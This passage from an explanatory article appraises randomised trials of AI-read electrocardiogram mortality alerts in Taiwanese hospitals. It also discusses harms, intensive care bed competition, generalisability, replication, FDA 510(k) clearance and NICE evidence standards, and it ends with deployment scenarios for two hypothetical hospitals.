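Almost all of the benefit was among the flagged patients, with one fewer death for every 14 of them. The hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90), and that range converts to between 10 and 49 flagged patients per death prevented. A test of whether the effect differed between flagged and other patients gave a p-value of 0.026.

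The software flagged 8.9% of patients in the AI group as high-risk and 8.6% in the control group, where nobody saw the result, so the 31% reduction appears to come from comparing all the flagged patients in both groups. That makes it a randomised comparison, although the American Heart Association's description of high-risk cases "where physicians used AI results" makes it sound like a comparison by use, with all the problems of the stethoscope trial. Lin and colleagues say they planned the comparison in advance, but it isn't in the registry entry.

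The same doctors treated both groups, so, as in MASAI, habits they picked up from the software could have hidden some of its benefit. The trial could also have overstated the benefit if doctors came to rely on the warnings and paid less attention to patients without one. The software never sent warnings about control patients, however ill they were, so this reliance would have left them worse off than patients in a hospital without the software.

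### What did the doctors do differently?

The message didn't tell doctors what was wrong with the patient. According to MedPath, it said that the electrocardiogram indicated a high risk of death and asked the doctor to "intensively attend to patient's conditions".

Flagged patients in the AI group got more intensive care, more treatment for abnormal heart rhythms, and more heart scans and blood tests. Of these patients, 0.2% died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of flagged patients in the control group. The hazard ratio of 0.07 is a very large effect, but it is based on one or two deaths in the AI group and about 16 in the control group, so its confidence interval is wide (0.01 to 0.56).

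The drop in heart deaths also accounts for only 2.2 of the 7 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from fewer deaths from other causes, which is harder to explain with an electrocardiogram. But in the control group, a high-risk reading also predicted deaths from sepsis and cancer, so the software may detect that a patient is seriously ill without detecting why. A doctor who went back to the bedside might then find an infection early, though few cancer deaths would be preventable this way.

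In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, Topol calls the reduction among flagged patients "remarkable" and as good as that from the most effective medical treatments, but considers the unknown mechanism the trial's main limitation. This is also a practical problem, because a hospital that installs the software can't be sure of reproducing the doctors' responses that saved lives if it doesn't know which ones they were.

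### Harms and intensive care beds

Counting deaths from all causes is a strength because it captures any fatal harm, but it misses nonfatal harms. The registered secondary outcomes were death from cardiovascular disease, drugs for abnormal rhythms, blood salt tests and heart examinations. None of them measures unnecessary treatment, complications of extra procedures or the effects of frequent interruptions on doctors.

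Most flagged patients would have survived for 90 days without an alert, as 77% of those in the control group did. If the alert saved 7 in every 100 flagged patients and 16 died despite it, the other 77 had whatever extra tests and treatment it prompted without any survival benefit within 90 days. The software also failed to flag more than half of the patients who died in the control group.

Extra intensive care for some patients may also have meant less for others. Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two equally ill patients, one in each group. The doctor gets a message about the patient in the AI group and gives that patient the bed, while the control patient stays on the ward and dies. The trial would record a death in the control group and none in the AI group, although the message only changed who died. If the hospital then used the software for everyone, both patients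 would trigger a message, but there would still be only one bed.

Nobody has shown that this happened. The researchers could check the death rate among similar patients in the months before the trial. If it was also about 4.3%, the trial probably didn't harm the control group. If it was lower, some of the apparent benefit came from harm to the control group.

### Would it work in another hospital?

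Topol notes that the patients came from two hospitals in Taiwan. The software may be less accurate elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review by members of the trial team, reports the accuracy of the team's model for predicting death on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.89 on patients from the hospital where it was developed and 0.86 on a second large hospital group, but only about 0.69 on two Brazilian databases. The change of location isn't the only reason for the drop, because the Brazilian tests covered deaths over two and five years instead of one, and deaths over longer periods are harder to predict.

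The cut-off for sending an alert may work even less well at other hospitals. Another team's model in the same review would have triggered false alarms for 24% of survivors at the original hospital and 67% in a British research database. A hospital can check this easily by running the software on last year's stored electrocardiograms, since it already knows which of those patients died. If the software flags about 9% of patients, and about 23% of those flagged died within 90 days, the local patients resemble those in the trial.

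To make such a check, the hospital needs to know exactly what the researchers tested. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the CONSORT checklist for reporting trials, adds 14 items for this purpose. As Taj and colleagues summarise it, researchers should specify:

- which version of the algorithm they used
- how they handled the data that went into it
- how clinicians and the software interacted
- what happened when the input was of poor quality or unlike the data the model had learned from

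It also asks them to report any analysis of the software's errors and to state whether others can access the software. For the Taiwanese trial, Lin and colleagues have published the code for training such a model, but the trained model is proprietary.

CONSORT-AI is a reporting standard, so a trial can comply with every item and still have a poor design or a useless outcome. It does make missing information easy for a hospital to spot. If a paper doesn't give the software's version, for example, the hospital can't tell whether the product on offer is the version that worked in the trial.

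### Has anyone repeated it?

The mortality trial has apparently not been repeated. Lin and colleagues' review, published in December 2025, lists 11 prospective studies of AI-read electrocardiograms, and none is a repeat of that trial. Taj and colleagues searched until the end of May 2026 and found no other randomised trial of AI decision support in internal medicine with death as its primary outcome. This is typical of the field, since no two of the 54 trials that Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed tested the same system in the same clinical context.

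In the second Taiwanese trial, Tsai and colleagues found no difference in deaths within 30 days (hazard ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). The result is very weak evidence against the mortality alert, because that software looked for weak hearts instead of predicting death, and the interval is compatible with a reduction of up to 16% in the hazard of death. The trial does show that the same team, sending alerts in the same hospital, can improve diagnosis without a detectable effect on survival.

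The results were more discouraging in a Dutch trial of software that predicts death from blood tests, age and sex. The software had outperformed specialists in earlier studies, according to the protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*. Yet ReachMD reports that doctors who saw its score rarely changed what they did, and that their patients were about as likely to go to intensive care as other patients. The trial had 1,303 patients and 90 deaths, far too few to detect a 17% reduction. The doctors also saw the score only after they had examined the patient and made a preliminary plan, whereas the Taiwanese message arrived unprompted. A prediction may be more useful if it comes before the doctor has decided.

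The best supporting evidence comes from Advance Alert Monitor, an American system included in Taj and colleagues' review. It calculates every ward patient's risk each hour, and nurses working remotely review the alerts. Across 19 hospitals, deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower where the system was in use, after statistical adjustment. This is very close to the Taiwanese figure of 17%, but the American study wasn't randomised, and its system came with a team of nurses to act on the alerts.

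An independent repeat of the Taiwanese trial would be especially valuable because the institution behind it has licensed the algorithm to Quanta Computer, a manufacturer, and 13 of its authors may profit from the algorithm's use outside Taiwan's military hospitals. A repeat that randomised all patients, as the first trial did, would need about 22,000 to have 80% power to detect the same effect. If researchers randomised only flagged patients, as in the Danish trial of emergency calls, they would need about 1,000, and could find them by running the software on some 11,000 patients. To detect a smaller effect, in line with the sceptic's 10%, they would need about 2,100 flagged patients.

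### What regulatory clearance adds

When asked about evidence, a manufacturer may point to its product's clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices cleared by 2023, 668 of them through this route. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that 510(k) clearance doesn't require prospective testing in people.

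Clearance allows the company to sell the device for a stated use and requires it to report serious problems afterwards. But a device can be cleared as equivalent to an older one that was never shown to help patients, and a third device can then be cleared as equivalent to the second.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (August 2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tried to trace the evidence behind every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. The primary outcome was accuracy or another surrogate in 28 of those trials, a process measure such as staff efficiency in three, and something patients would care about, such as death or serious illness, in the other three. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the linked trials.

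The count is certainly too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed most trials that independent researchers ran after a product went on sale. The pooled analysis of polyp-finding software included 44 randomised trials, more than Abulibdeh and colleagues found for all AI devices, although not all of that software is sold in the United States.

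epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026) tells doctors that almost all authorised AI devices "have been validated solely on accuracy or other surrogate measures". That is probably close to the truth, but the study doesn't establish it. For 1,323 devices it found no linked trial at all, and it didn't investigate what other tests the manufacturers had done. The earlier count of 691 devices fills part of the gap. The FDA's summaries named a study design for 368 of them, and only six had a randomised trial. Even if the true number of devices tested on patients' health is ten times the three in the title, that is about 2% of those on the market. The sensible conclusion for a hospital is that clearance is a condition for buying a device and tells it very little about whether patients will benefit.

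NICE's evidence standards framework for digital health technologies is closer to what a hospital needs. It is non-binding guidance for companies and NHS buyers. The 2022 version sorts products into three tiers by purpose and risk. The lowest tier is for systems that save money or staff time without directly affecting patients' health, such as software that drafts appointment letters. The middle tier is for products that help people manage their own health, and the highest is for those that diagnose, treat or guide care.

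Companies with products in the highest tier should demonstrate the benefits they claim in a study that compares the product with current care in a setting relevant to the UK. They should also show that it works in everyday use and agree how to track its performance over time. The Taiwanese alert would belong in this tier. Its trial is much better than most companies could offer, but a British buyer would still have to ask for evidence from a hospital more like its own. Under 510(k), by contrast, the main comparison is with another device.

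Shanmugam and colleagues found that requirements vary between countries, so clearance in one country is a poor guide to what the manufacturer had to prove in another. Buyers will therefore always have to do some of the evaluation themselves. According to epocrates, Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep a list of approved AI tools, much as they do for drugs, and check each tool against local standards before and after adding it.

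### Two hospitals, two decisions

Suppose a large teaching hospital in Taiwan records electrocardiograms from 20,000 emergency and ward patients a year. When it runs the software on last year's recordings, the software flags 9% of patients, and 22% of those flagged died within 90 days. Doctors are on duty all night, and intensive care usually has a free bed.

This hospital should deploy the alert with monitoring. Its doctors can handle the expected five or so alerts a day. The alert would prevent about 140 deaths a year if the trial's estimate is right, or about 87 if the sceptic's estimate is right. At the least favourable end of the confidence interval, it would prevent about nine deaths a year with some 1,800 alerts, which would be disappointing but not disastrous. The hospital should record how often the software raises an alert, how soon a doctor sees the patient, what the doctor does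 and how often intensive care is full. If the share of patients flagged doubles, or doctors stop responding, the hospital should switch the alert off until it knows why.

This hospital could run the repeat trial instead, since it would have enough flagged patients within 15 months, but it would have to withhold the alert from about 1,060 of them. If the sceptic's estimate is right, about 50 of those patients would die who would have lived with the alert. Those deaths would be hard to justify for the sake of certainty when the hospital is so similar to the original ones. The case for a trial would be much stronger if the beds were usually full.

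Suppose a district hospital in England has 6,000 such patients a year. Its intensive care unit is full on most nights, and nurses already call a doctor when a scoring system shows that a patient's pulse or breathing is getting worse. On last year's recordings, the software flags 25% of patients, and only 9% of those flagged died.

If the alert still cut deaths among flagged patients by 31%, it would prevent about 42 deaths a year here, so the hospital shouldn't dismiss it. But there is little reason to expect the same reduction. The alerts would be less accurate than in the trial and nearly three times as common per patient, the existing scores may already identify many of the same people, and there would often be no bed for a flagged patient. The hospital could raise the cut-off until the software flagged only 9% of patients, but nobody has tested the alert at that setting.

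This hospital should join a further trial and not use the software outside it. Alone, the hospital would need about eight years to detect an effect half as large as the one in Taiwan, while five similar hospitals together could do it in under two. The hospitals should switch the alert on and off for whole weeks at a time, chosen at random, so that patients with an alert don't compete for beds with patients without one. Randomizing by week would make the trial somewhat longer, because patients treated in the same week tend to have similar care. If no such trial is under way and none can be arranged, the hospital should not deploy the software for now. The money would probably do more good spent on another nurse to respond to the warnings the hospital already gets.
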